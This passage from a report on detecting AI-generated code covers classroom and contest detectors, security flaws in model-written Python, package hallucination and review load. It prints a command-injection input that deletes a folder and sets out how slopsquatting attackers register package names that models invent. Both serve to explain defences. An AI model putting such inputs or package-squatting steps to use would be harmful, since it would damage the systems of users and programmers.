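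However, Hoq and colleagues split the programs into training and test sets at random, so both sets covered the same ten problems. The classifiers may have learned ChatGPT's usual answers to those problems more than its general style, as Hoq and colleagues acknowledge. The study treats student code as the class to find, and one classifier found 87% of it. That classifier therefore mislabeled about 13% of the student programs as generated, which is a false-positive rate in this report's terms, although the study called generated code "effortless to detect".

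Idialu and colleagues studied Python and used many more problems. They took 399 problems from CodeChef, a programming contest site, and two human solutions to each. The solutions dated from 2020, before AI assistants were available. GPT-4 wrote two more per problem, for a total of 1,596 solutions. They removed all comments because generated code can contain so many that the task would become too easy. A classifier using 140 measurements of style reached an F1 score of 0.91. When they also excluded features that a cheater could easily change, such as blank lines, F1 fell only to 0.89.

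The same approach did much worse on coursework. In the thesis *Classifying Code as Human Authored or GPT-4 Generated*, Idialu (2024) trained and tested a classifier on assignments from a real introductory course, and F1 dropped to 0.69. The ROC AUC was 0.73, so given one human program and one generated program, the classifier would rate the human one as more likely to be generated about a quarter of the time. It labeled 13 of 54 submissions from 2023 as generated, but that count is very rough because the classifier's accuracy was 73%.

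Newer detectors built for particular courses score far higher. Baek and colleagues trained code models on student and generated Python, and on explanations written by GPT-4o, and report over 99% accuracy. It is also encouraging that their detector flagged almost nothing from 2022, when few students had access to a chatbot. Ramachandra and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of student submissions in C++ and an equal number of generated ones. According to Racovan and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99, but it relies on assignments that stay the same from term to term and was trained on output from only a few models. A teacher who writes new exercises every year cannot count on the same results.

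Teachers judging by eye did worse than these classifiers in the one direct test covered here. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants looked at 32 solutions to four assignments. They were right 69% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 22%, with large differences between individuals. Teachers have seen much more generated code since then, but the models have also changed.

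### Beginners' code

A beginners' course gives a detector one advantage, which is that the teacher knows what the students have learned. One exercise in the course that Chen and colleagues studied asked for a function that subtracts a given amount from every number in a list. Two possible answers are:

```python
def lower_all(numbers, amount):
    result = []
    for number in numbers:
        result.append(number - amount)
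    return result
```

```python
def lower_all(numbers, amount):
    return [number - amount for number in numbers]
```

The second uses a list comprehension, which the course did not teach. Chen and colleagues treated this as one of four signs of copying, along with comments, printing that the question did not ask for, and code outside the required function. About 85% of the answers they collected from ChatGPT and homework sites had at least one of these signs. They reported a false-positive rate of around 10%, but this was their estimate of the share of flagged answers that were students' own work, which corresponds to a precision of about 90%.

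List comprehensions are ordinary Python to anyone who has programmed before, so this evidence casts suspicion on experienced students. Chen and colleagues warn against using the signs they identified to judge individuals, and add that students could ask a model to avoid those signs. Racovan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which checks for untaught features and unusual spacing caught only 44% of ChatGPT's programs.

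One instructor interviewed by Gu and colleagues avoided having to judge authorship by allowing students to use only what the class had covered. On the first homework, half the class lost marks for using a function the instructor had deliberately not taught. The rule is easy to enforce, but it also penalizes students who read ahead.

Small exercises, like short interview answers, leave little room for style. About half of the submissions to the first Dutch assignment perfectly matched another in the class in both years, with or without chatbots. Comparing the code with a student's earlier work may not help either. *ChatGPT in the classroom* (2024) points out that a course may have only four projects, and that a student's style ought to change as she learns.

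Starter code weakens the evidence further. If the assignment supplies a function's name and parameters, they will be the same in a student's answer and a model's. At Purdue, some blocks of code that had appeared suddenly turned out to come from the assignment description.

Model use may also be harder to detect when it is widespread. Argus gives less weight to features that are common in the class, so nobody gets a high score for something the assignment required. But if half the class picks up the same habit from a chatbot, Argus will give that habit less weight too.

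### What teachers do about it

Some teachers ban models and try to enforce the ban. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported on one such attempt in the University of Chicago's introductory Python course. In autumn 2024 Anne Rogers, who taught the course, emailed the class to offer students a chance to report themselves. Those who did lost a letter grade on each homework involved, while suspects who did not could face a formal accusation and fail the course. Many reported themselves. Rogers said that code far beyond the course is a fairly sure sign of model use unless the student can explain where they learned it, but that with "vanilla" code it is "really, really hard to tell".

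A confession is better evidence than a guess from style, though an innocent student who feared a formal case might also have confessed to get the smaller penalty. The investigation went on for weeks into the next term. One instructor who spoke to Gu and colleagues had time to submit only a quarter of reported cases. Argus reduced the median review to about a minute and a half per student, but three people still spent around eight hours each.

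Rogers thinks there would be no hope without penalties, and Racovan and colleagues argue that finding students early lets teachers help them before they fall too far behind. Delphino objects that the copy can be compared with the original in a traditional plagiarism case, while a case about AI has no original to show. Purdue University, on its page of AI resources, advises instructors not to use AI detectors as the only evidence. Hoq and colleagues suggested offering help to students who often trigger a detector's alarm. That seems the safest use of a detector, because a false alarm would then lead only to a conversation with the student.

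Accused students can have trouble defending themselves. A student advocate at Chicago told the Maroon that accusations about code are harder to dispute than those about essays, for which students can often show a document history. *Navigating the intersection of AI and academic integrity* (Lozano, 2025) features Aldan Creo, a data science graduate student at UC San Diego who denies having used AI on a homework assignment. Detectors had not flagged the work, but Creo was told in office hours to "write more like a human". Creo does not say whether the homework involved code, so this is at best a related case.

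Other teachers have stopped trying to police homework and now base grades on supervised exams instead. A computer science professor told Fortune (2023) that there would be a "big shift back to paper-based tests", and nine of the 13 instructors in Gu and colleagues' study now use paper exams in some form. One course fails anyone who scores below 50% on the exams combined, and another bases 65% of the grade on them. Paper is safer than laptops, on which one instructor had caught students using ChatGPT even in supervised quizzes.

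This lets the teacher grade students without having to decide who wrote the homework. Chen and colleagues favor a similar approach, in which homework is practice and counts for little or nothing. But some students do badly in exams because of anxiety, and writing code by hand takes practice that many courses do not provide. Gu and colleagues also point out that an exam does not directly help a student who has let a model do the practice, and she may not find out how little she has learned until she fails.

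A third group permits AI and teaches students to use it well. One instructor shows beginners a prompt that gives the chatbot their code and error message and asks for questions instead of a fix. In *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026), students could use AI on assignments but then took written quizzes about them. In a survey, 93% said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code before submitting it. However, these are students' opinions of their own learning, and understanding a program takes less skill than writing one.

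Turner (2025) writes in *How do you design AI-resistant assignments?* that it now "feels impossible" to create take-home work that models cannot do, and describes a colleague who allows any use of AI but follows it with an oral exam. Teachers often combine permission with supervision in this way. The case for a ban is strongest in first courses, where students have not yet learned to write or check code themselves. Rogers supports a ban there but is happy for colleagues to allow AI in advanced classes. However, a ban on AI in homework depends mostly on students' cooperation unless a teacher can watch them work.

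### Programming contests

Contests have less room for compromise because they rank people, and a cheater may take another competitor's place. The University of Waterloo did not release the results of its 2025 Canadian Computing Competition (The Logic, 2025). Many students use their results to support applications to Waterloo or to win places on national teams. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Canadian University Cancels Coding Competition Over Suspected AI Cheating*, the organizers said that many students had submitted code "they did not write themselves", which could also include code from other people. Withholding everyone's results meant that the organizers did not have to judge each program, but honest competitors lost their results too. Rankings returned the next year in CEMC's *Canadian Computing Competition Results Booklet* (2026).

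A similar problem led to the Droid dataset. Daniil Orel was helping to run Kazakhstan's selection for the 2025 International Olympiad in AI when he noticed several submissions that seemed entirely generated. He found it very hard to tell the students' code from the output of coding assistants and began to wonder how many other cases he had missed, according to *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI.

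## Software reliability, security and accountability

Teachers and contest organizers ask who wrote a program because they have to judge its author, whereas software maintainers and auditors can learn most of what they need to judge the code by testing and reading it. Knowing the code's origin would save them work if machine-generated code had more faults than human-written code, or different ones. Origin may also matter for questions that testing can't answer, such as who is responsible for the code and which license covers it.

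### Security flaws and invented packages

This function counts the lines in a file by running a command on the operating system:

```python
import subprocess

def count_lines(filename):
    return subprocess.check_output(f"wc -l {filename}", shell=True)
```

The code pastes the file name into a command and hands the command to the system's shell. If visitors to a website can choose the name, one of them can enter `scores.txt; rm -rf data`, and the shell will count the lines and then delete the folder `data`. Passing the list `["wc", "-l", filename]` without `shell=True` prevents this, because the name then reaches the counting program as a single piece of text. The flaw, known as OS command injection, has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the kinds of mistakes that attackers exploit. People make this mistake too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI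 Code in the Wild* that models learn from public code that contains such flaws and may reproduce them.

A second problem concerns packages, the ready-made code that Python programmers download from the Python Package Index (PyPI) with the command `pip install`. Because a model generates likely text, it may name a package that does not exist. Python makes the mistake easy because a package can have one name in the index and another in the code:

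```python
# The package that provides this module is called scikit-image.
from skimage import io
```

The statement `import skimage` is correct, but the package is named `scikit-image`, and a model trained on many examples of the import may output the command `pip install skimage`. When nobody has registered a name, the command fails and does no harm, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and PyPI does not review first uploads. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes an attack known as slopsquatting. The attacker prompts models for code, collects the nonexistent package names in their output, registers malicious packages under those names and waits for a programmer to install one.

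Churilov gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions, half of them about Python. Depending on the model, 4.4% to 6.0% of the Python packages it mentioned did not exist. An earlier study that used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, across Python and JavaScript. Leading commercial models have therefore hardly improved, while the one open model in the new test has caught up with them.

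Small models that people run on their own machines do worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models, some very small, did not exist. Letting the models retrieve relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%. In a similar test of local models in *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier marked 179 of 823 package recommendations as suspect. About half of the suspect packages did not exist. The rest, including `skimage`, were registered but had odd-looking descriptions.

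Attackers have so far made little use of the package names that language models invent. Of the 2,282 Python and JavaScript names invented by the five models Churilov tested, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one with malware. But 104 of the names were invented by all five models, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that hosted malware until the registries removed it.

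A maintainer can look up every package name in a program within seconds, whoever wrote it, but the results can mislead. A valid import may have a different name from its package, and Churilov had to correct an earlier count that wrongly included such imports. A package that exists may also belong to an attacker. A detector's report that a model probably wrote the file doesn't make either problem easier to solve.

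### Code that nobody understands

Some code works but leaves the next programmer guessing:

```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    return min(2 ** attempt, 37)
```

Suppose a function doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt, up to 37 seconds. The limit may exist because a server closes idle connections after 40 seconds, or it may be arbitrary. A colleague who chose it herself may remember why. If she accepted it from a model without asking for the reason, the team can only leave it alone or change it and see whether anything breaks.

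Human-written code has the same problem, because programmers forget their reasons and change jobs. The usual remedy is code review, in which a second person reads each change and asks about anything odd. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests (proposed changes that others can examine before they join the main code) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

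The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers looked at rose from about 19% to 84%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than its author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for both groups.

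A team that worries about unread code can search its review history for changes that nobody examined. The history is more direct evidence than a guess about authorship, and it also turns up unchecked code written by humans. But a reviewer who approved a change without comment may have barely looked at it. He and colleagues found that such approvals made up a growing part of reviewers' work.

### Unclear licenses

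Public code often comes with conditions. Suppose a project contains this function:

```python
# SPDX-License-Identifier: GPL-3.0-or-later
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split())
```

The comment places the code under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing it to make the program's source code available under the same license. A model trained on the project could reproduce the function without the comment. This example is probably too short and ordinary for copyright to protect, but the same could happen with two hundred lines. A programmer who pasted them into a commercial product would see no sign of the license.

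Python's developers have argued about the licensing of AI-generated code in a forum thread, *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*. One post quotes policy wording that makes contributors responsible for ensuring that their submissions, including any material made with AI, are free of licensing conflicts. The poster doubts that any contributor could ensure this with current models, and thinks a policy should state this. Another participant replies that experienced programmers have also absorbed patterns from other people's code, and that even unconscious copying can infringe copyright. Python's contributor agreement offers little help because, as another post notes, it never explicitly states that contributors must have the right to license what they submit.

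A detector cannot establish whether code derives from a licensed project either, because a person can copy licensed code by hand and a model can write a function that resembles no particular existing code. A more direct test is to compare the code with a collection of licensed projects, using the fingerprinting methods built to detect plagiarism. Those methods may miss a thorough rewrite, which can still derive from the original according to the policy wording quoted in the thread.

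### Whether machine-generated Python is worse

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments such as "by ChatGPT". They examined the files with CodeQL, a static analyzer that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Among Python files, 16.2% of those credited to ChatGPT and 18.5% of those credited to GitHub Copilot contained at least one catalogued weakness. The most severe types they found were SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, and OS command injection.

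Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files to compare those percentages with, so it is unclear whether they are unusually high. They also treated everything below the comment as machine-generated, but the median distance from the comment to the first weakness was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the code with weaknesses. They acknowledge that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than average.

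Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made a matched comparison. They took 285,249 human-written Python functions from public projects and paired each with versions by three models, which worked from the function's first line and its docstring, the description that programmers put at the top. The models were an early version of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, all released before 2025. Two static analyzers then checked every version, Pylint for likely defects and Semgrep for security flaws:

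| Author | Functions with a Pylint finding | Functions with a Semgrep finding |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | 38.8% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% |

The human code falls between the models on Pylint's measure, but the measure is strange. Nearly half of the findings in human code came from a single rule against using names that begin with an underscore from outside their class, something experienced programmers often do on purpose. The models' most common fault was leaving a parameter unused, probably in part because they had to keep the original function's parameters without access to the rest of the project.

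The security results are less favorable to the models. ChatGPT's functions triggered 13,419 warnings of OS command injection, compared with 2,243 for the human-written functions. About half of the findings in the human code were failures to check for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates as informational. The models' functions were also about half as long on average, so the difference per line is larger than the difference in the table. However, Improta and colleagues did not test whether any function worked, and a static analyzer's warning does not prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

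*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) is the conference version of the same study and reports the same total of 429,247 Pylint findings for human Python, so it is not independent confirmation.

Newer models seem to have closed part of the gap. Improta and colleagues gave 200 difficult Python tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its code had defects about as often as the human programmers' code (63% of tasks against 62%) but had security findings more often (28.0% against 15.5%). High-severity findings appeared in 7.5% of its answers and 1.5% of the human ones. The tasks came from a set chosen because at least two of the older models had several findings on them, and no such condition applied to the human code. This biases the comparison against models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work.

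The results differ for code that people have decided to keep. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, also searched GitHub for comments crediting AI tools, but worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They matched 36,855 code units and 7,471 files with human-written code of similar size, in the same language, from the same project before its first known use of AI. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of machine-generated code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human-written code. High-risk alerts were almost equally common in both overall, but in Python the human-written code had more.

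Mao and colleagues suggest that developers may revise a model's code before committing it. The code in a project would then differ from the raw output that Improta and colleagues tested, which would reconcile the two results. The study by Mao and colleagues is more relevant to someone auditing finished software, while the one by Improta and colleagues is more relevant to someone who has just received an answer from a chatbot. However, many of the alerts in both groups concerned unused code, so a lower total does not mean the code is much safer.

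Mao and colleagues also found that machine-generated code needed more follow-up changes within 90 days and took longer to settle, although the difference was small after a week. The human-written code came from periods when the project's size was steady, which could itself make that code look more stable.

Data from the company that He and colleagues studied are further evidence against a sudden loss of quality. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. He and colleagues attribute part of that increase, a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level, to developers' own use of AI. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bugs can go unnoticed for months, and He and colleagues warn that their measures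 miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company also used several programming languages, so the results are not specific to Python.

Controlled experiments with programmers have also produced conflicting results. Schreiber and Tippe cite one in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, and another in which those with an assistant wrote more secure code.

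Wang and colleagues tried to study security without relying on comments. They ran a detector over changes to GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects and more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. Some types of weakness were overrepresented in the code it marked as AI-written, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. But the human-written code in their evaluation data dated from 2008 to 2010, so a detector could do well on it partly by telling old code from new. If the detector mistook newer human-written code for AI-written code, any comparison of weaknesses between the two groups would be distorted.

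Raw model output seems more prone than human-written code to certain security flaws, especially command injection. But for Python that people have reviewed and kept, the best-matched comparison suggests that model-generated code is less prone to such flaws.

### Whether to check flagged code first

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 functions and time to read about 3,000. She could run a detector and start with the functions it flags. In this illustration, models wrote 30% of the functions, and 6% of the machine-generated functions and 4% of the human-written ones have a defect. The detector flags 90% of the machine-generated functions and 5% of the human-written ones.

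| | Functions | Defective | Flagged | Flagged and defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 3,000 | 180 | 2,700 | 162 |
| Human-written | 7,000 | 280 | 350 | 14 |
| Total | 10,000 | 460 | 3,050 | 176 |

Of the 3,050 flagged functions, 176 (5.8%) are defective, compared with 4.6% of all functions. If the auditor spots every defect in what she reads, she will find 176 defects in the flagged functions, compared with about 140 in 3,050 functions chosen at random. The unflagged functions contain the other 284 defects, 62% of the total.

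The calculation assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often on sound and defective code. With *m* for the defect rate of machine-generated code and *h* for that of human-written code, it comes down to

defect rate of flagged code = precision × *m* + (1 − precision) × *h*.

Precision is already 89% here, and a perfect detector would raise the result only from 5.8% to 6%. The gain is small because the two kinds of code have similar defect rates, and no improvement to the detector can change that. The published figures can take the place of the invented ones, with the same detector and the same 30% share:

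| Source of the rates | Machine | Human | Flagged code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Improta and colleagues, ChatGPT security findings | 8.0% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Improta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 on difficult tasks | 28.0% | 15.5% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| Mao and colleagues, alerts per 1,000 lines, all languages | 10.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 12.5 |

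The gain is less than 40% even on tasks chosen because they are hard for models. With the rates from Mao and colleagues, the auditor would do better to start with the code that the detector did *not* flag.

The method also becomes less useful as models write more of the code. If they wrote 90% of the functions, the detector would flag about 82% of all functions. The flagged code would have a defect rate of 6.0%, compared with 5.8% overall, so the flags would barely help an auditor decide where to begin.

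Automated tests and static analyzers can usually run on all 10,000 functions, so there is no need to choose which ones to check by origin. Other shortcuts for choosing which functions a person should read may also be unhelpful. Improta and colleagues found that common complexity measures gave little information about security findings once they accounted for code length. It makes more sense for reviewers to start with code that handles passwords, payments or input from strangers, where a flaw would do the most damage.

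Knowing whether a model wrote the code could still help a reviewer decide what to look for. Models often write shell commands unsafely, for example, so a reviewer could check the generated code for unsafe commands. But searching the whole project for `shell=True` takes no longer and also finds the ones that people wrote.

### Responsibility and reviewers' time

Who should answer for the code is a separate question from how many defects it has. *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, which covers contributions to the standard version of Python, states, "You are responsible for what you submit." This rule applies whether the work was drafted with an AI tool or written by hand, so the maintainers can enforce it without finding out which it was. The *Generative AI* policy of Cookiecutter Django, a project that provides website templates, encourages the use of AI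 but asks for meaningful human judgment, and it also makes the contributor responsible for the result.

Palisadoes' *AI Use Policy* goes further by requiring authors to understand the main ideas of their code from end to end and to justify the design during review. When a reviewer asks why they made a change, the answer should never be "I'm not sure. The AI did it." A maintainer can test this by asking about a line such as the 37-second limit above. Someone who has studied a model's code can pass, and someone who copied another person's code without reading it will probably fail.

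Some rules do depend on how the code was produced. The Carpentries, an organization that teaches researchers to program, forbids contributions by AI agents in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*. It considers them a security risk because no person is involved after the initial instructions. A detector that examines only finished code is poorly suited to enforcing this rule, because an agent working alone can submit the same code as a person who checks a chatbot's answer. Account activity and the contributor's replies to questions are better evidence.

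The strongest practical reason to ask whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code is the time it takes to review. A contributor can now generate a thousand lines in minutes, but a volunteer may need hours to read them. Wasser, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating LLMs in Open Source*, explain that generated code sometimes strains the volunteers at pyOpenSci, which runs peer review for scientific Python software. This can be a problem even when the code is no worse than average, because maintainers can no longer assume that a contributor spent time on the code before asking them to review it.

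A maintainer who suspects that nobody has read a submission can ask for an explanation before reviewing it. The Carpentries suggest a standard reply to contributions that seem to break their policy. The reply states that the work would take extensive review and needs further justification before any discussion. If the maintainer has guessed wrong, the contributor only has to explain the change.

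## Measuring AI use across large code collections

Maintainers have to judge particular pieces of code, but economists and software researchers often want to know only what share of a large body of code language models wrote and how fast that share is growing. Estimating this doesn't involve accusing any individual of using a model. The estimate can also be fairly accurate even when the detector misclassifies many single functions, provided the researchers know how often it errs.

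### Python functions on GitHub, 2019 to 2024

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of AI use in Python code in *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026). They collected about 31 million commits made to open-source Python projects from 2019 through 2024. The commits came from 100,097 GitHub users in the United States and samples totaling 60,000 developers in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The classifier examined five million functions from these commits. According to a 2025 version of the paper, they kept a function only if the commit changed more than 80% of its lines, which excluded small repairs to old functions.

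Training a detector requires functions of known origin. The human examples included functions that GitHub users wrote in 2018, before any model could write useful code. Because Python style changes over the years, the training set also included human solutions from HumanEval and a related benchmark, which are sets of small programming problems used to test whether models' code works. In the 2025 version, the training set had 4,000 human functions in total.

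Each human function then got a machine-generated counterpart. One language model described the function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from the description alone. For the `mean_score` function in the first section, the description might mention a list of records and the average of their scores, and the second model might write:

```python
def average_score(records):
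    """Return the mean score of a list of records."""
    if not records:
        return 0
    return sum(record["score"] for record in records) / len(records)
```

Both functions do nearly the same job, so their styles can be compared fairly. Using two models also makes details of the human version less likely to leak into the copy.

The detector is GraphCodeBERT, a model pretrained on code, with an added classification layer. GraphCodeBERT turns a function into a long list of numbers, which the added layer uses to label the function human or machine. Daniotti and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on their paired examples. It had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions held out from training.

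By the end of 2024, models were writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, up from about 5% in 2022. IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, an article from an Austrian university that took part in the research, lists 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. Wachs suggests in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* that blocked access to the leading models held back adoption in Russia and China. The Chinese figure is less certain because many programmers there use a different code-hosting site, Gitee.

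Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced users for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues also compared each US developer's output at different times. An increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The whole gain came from senior developers, and they found no significant effect among early-career developers.

The 29% figure covers only open-source Python, and it counts functions, so a three-line helper counts as much as a hundred-line parser. The classifier has no category for code written partly by a person and partly by a model. The data end in 2024, before the wide use of coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision.

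### Correcting for the detector's errors

The share of functions that a detector flags is not the share that models wrote, because some flags fall on human code and some machine code escapes. Let *y* be the true machine-generated share, *f* the flagged share, *t* the true-positive rate and *p* the false-positive rate. As with Fabric's cheating figures in the section on job interviews, correct and false flags add up to the flagged share:

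*f* = *t* × *y* + *p* × (1 − *y*)

Collecting the terms with *y* gives *f* − *p* = *y* × (*t* − *p*), and therefore

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Daniotti and colleagues used this correction throughout. Suppose a detector flags 30% of a collection, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The corrected estimate is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 29.4%. The raw figure is close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Among 10,000 functions, the detector would wrongly flag about 353 human-written ones and miss about 294 machine-generated ones.

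If the false-positive rate is really 10%, the same 30% flagged gives an estimate of (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. More data will not reveal this mistake. With a million functions, random sampling error in the flagged share is about a tenth of a percentage point, but the wrong false-positive rate adds four points to the estimate.

The error rates come from a much smaller sample. The 2025 version set aside a fifth of the labeled data for evaluation, which would include about 800 human functions. If the detector flagged 5% of those, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 6.5%, and the final estimate would shift by more than a point in either direction. That range also assumes that the 800 functions resemble the millions on GitHub, but solutions to benchmark problems may not, because they are small exercises with clear instructions.

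A detector also misses more AI-generated code when the models change. Daniotti and colleagues tested theirs on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations. It still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and retraining it on the newer models' code helped. If the true-positive rate in the example fell to 80% and nobody noticed, the estimated share of AI-generated code would still be 29.4%, but the true share would be 33.3%.

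### Why the correction cannot clear or convict one person

The formula subtracts the expected number of false alarms without identifying any of them. For a single flagged function, it gives (1 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 112% machine-generated, and for an unflagged one it gives −6%. These values are impossible for a single function and don't show whether it was machine-generated, but their average over thousands of functions is a sensible estimate of the machine-generated share.

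A handful of functions isn't much better than one for judging whether a programmer used AI. If someone writes eight functions by hand and the detector has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each, there is a 34% chance that it flags at least one. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of functions, so a person with a hundred functions would get a steadier score.

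A detector's errors on one person's code are seldom independent. It may repeatedly flag someone who writes a neat docstring for every function and checks every input, and a larger sample of her work would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Programmers like her do not bias a national total as long as the human-written sample used to estimate the false-positive rate contains her kind of code in the right proportion. The same condition applies to comparisons between countries. If the detector mistakes human-written code for a model's more often in one country than in others, a single correction for all countries will overstate that country's AI use.

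Daniotti and colleagues estimated individual developers' AI use from eight functions at a time, which made the estimates noisy. When they averaged over more functions, the apparent effect of AI on output grew, as one would expect if noise had been obscuring part of it. They could still detect a pattern by averaging across a hundred thousand developers, but a teacher with one student's homework can't do that.

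### When the error rates drift

A constant mistake in the false-positive rate distorts the level of an estimate more than its direction over time. A rate that changes can produce a trend out of nothing. In the invented figures below, models always write 20% of the code, and the researchers always correct with the rates that they measured in the first year:

| | True share | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
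|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 90% | 5% | 22% | 20.0% |
| Later, if human style changes | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% | 24.7% |
| Later, if newer models are harder to detect | 20% | 75% | 5% | 19% | 16.5% |

Human-written code could well become more like generated code. Programmers who read generated code all day may pick up its habits, and automatic formatters make everyone's layout more alike. Checking for this change requires recent code known to be human-written, which has been hard to find since 2022.

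Drift probably did not create the rise that Daniotti and colleagues found. Their 2025 version puts the share of AI-generated Python in the US at 0% in 2020, when the true share should have been close to zero. The estimated share then jumped after the GitHub Copilot preview, the ChatGPT launch and the GPT-4 release, and gradual changes in coding style would be unlikely to cause jumps at those times. Drift could still account for some of the growth between them.

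*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable estimates of AI use can be when the detector's false-positive rate hasn't been measured. Ji, Wang and colleagues ran DetectCodeGPT, a detector that needs no training examples, on eight well-known projects as they stood each October from 2021 to 2025. One of the eight, the data-analysis library pandas, is mostly Python. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of code flagged fell from 82% to 70% in Go-github, from 57% to 38% in Guava and from 41% to 26% in Kafka, but doubled from 11% to 22% in Act.

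Models cannot have written most of Go-github by October 2021, only months after Copilot's first preview. Ji and colleagues say the early figures are not evidence of AI use and suggest several other causes for them, including repetitive code and tests that resemble a model's output. In pandas, about two thirds of a sample of flagged code was tests. Ji and colleagues had no labeled code from these projects and used the detector's default threshold.

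Correcting the Go-github figures by treating all of the 2021 code as human-written gives an impossible result. The false-positive rate becomes 82%, and with a true-positive rate of 90%, the formula gives a machine-generated share of about −160% for 2025. The error rates must therefore have changed or been wrong from the start. Ji and colleagues prefer to read the figures as relative trends, and suggest that developers may now use models more selectively or that newer models write more like people. But when most flags are false alarms, a change in the amount of test code could move the trend just as easily. The same problem weakens their finding that company-run projects have a higher flagged share than community projects.

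### Comments and commit labels

Some developers state in their code that they used AI. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by GitHub Copilot" and "thanks ChatGPT", and collected 613 files from 586 repositories. The top of one Python script names its human developer "with help from GitHub CoPilot", but this credit doesn't show how much of the script Copilot wrote.

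They also surveyed 111 developers, of whom 76.6% said they always or sometimes declared AI-generated code and 23.4% said they never did. Those who declared it wanted to track the code for later review and debugging, or thought it was the ethical thing to do. Those who didn't had rewritten the code so heavily that a declaration seemed wrong, or saw asking a model as no different from consulting a programming forum. Counting comments that declare AI use therefore misses a lot of AI-generated code, especially code that developers have edited.

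Coding agents leave more regular traces, because many of them label their own commits with the "Co-authored-by" lines described in the first section. For example:

```text
Handle empty lists in mean_score

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for labels that mark an agent's work and for the instruction files that agents read. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. Both estimates are shares of projects, so a project with one labeled commit can count as much as one that agents write almost entirely. Users can switch the labels off, and ordinary autocompletion leaves no trace.

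The error formula shows what labels can offer. If hardly any human commits carry one, the false-positive rate is close to zero and the formula shrinks to

true share = labeled share / share of AI commits that carry a label.

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted commits have a label. If half do, the true share of commits that are AI-assisted is twice the labeled share, and if a tenth do, it is ten times as large. A label count is therefore a lower bound on AI use, and its trend can be misleading when developers change their settings or move to a tool that labels fewer commits.

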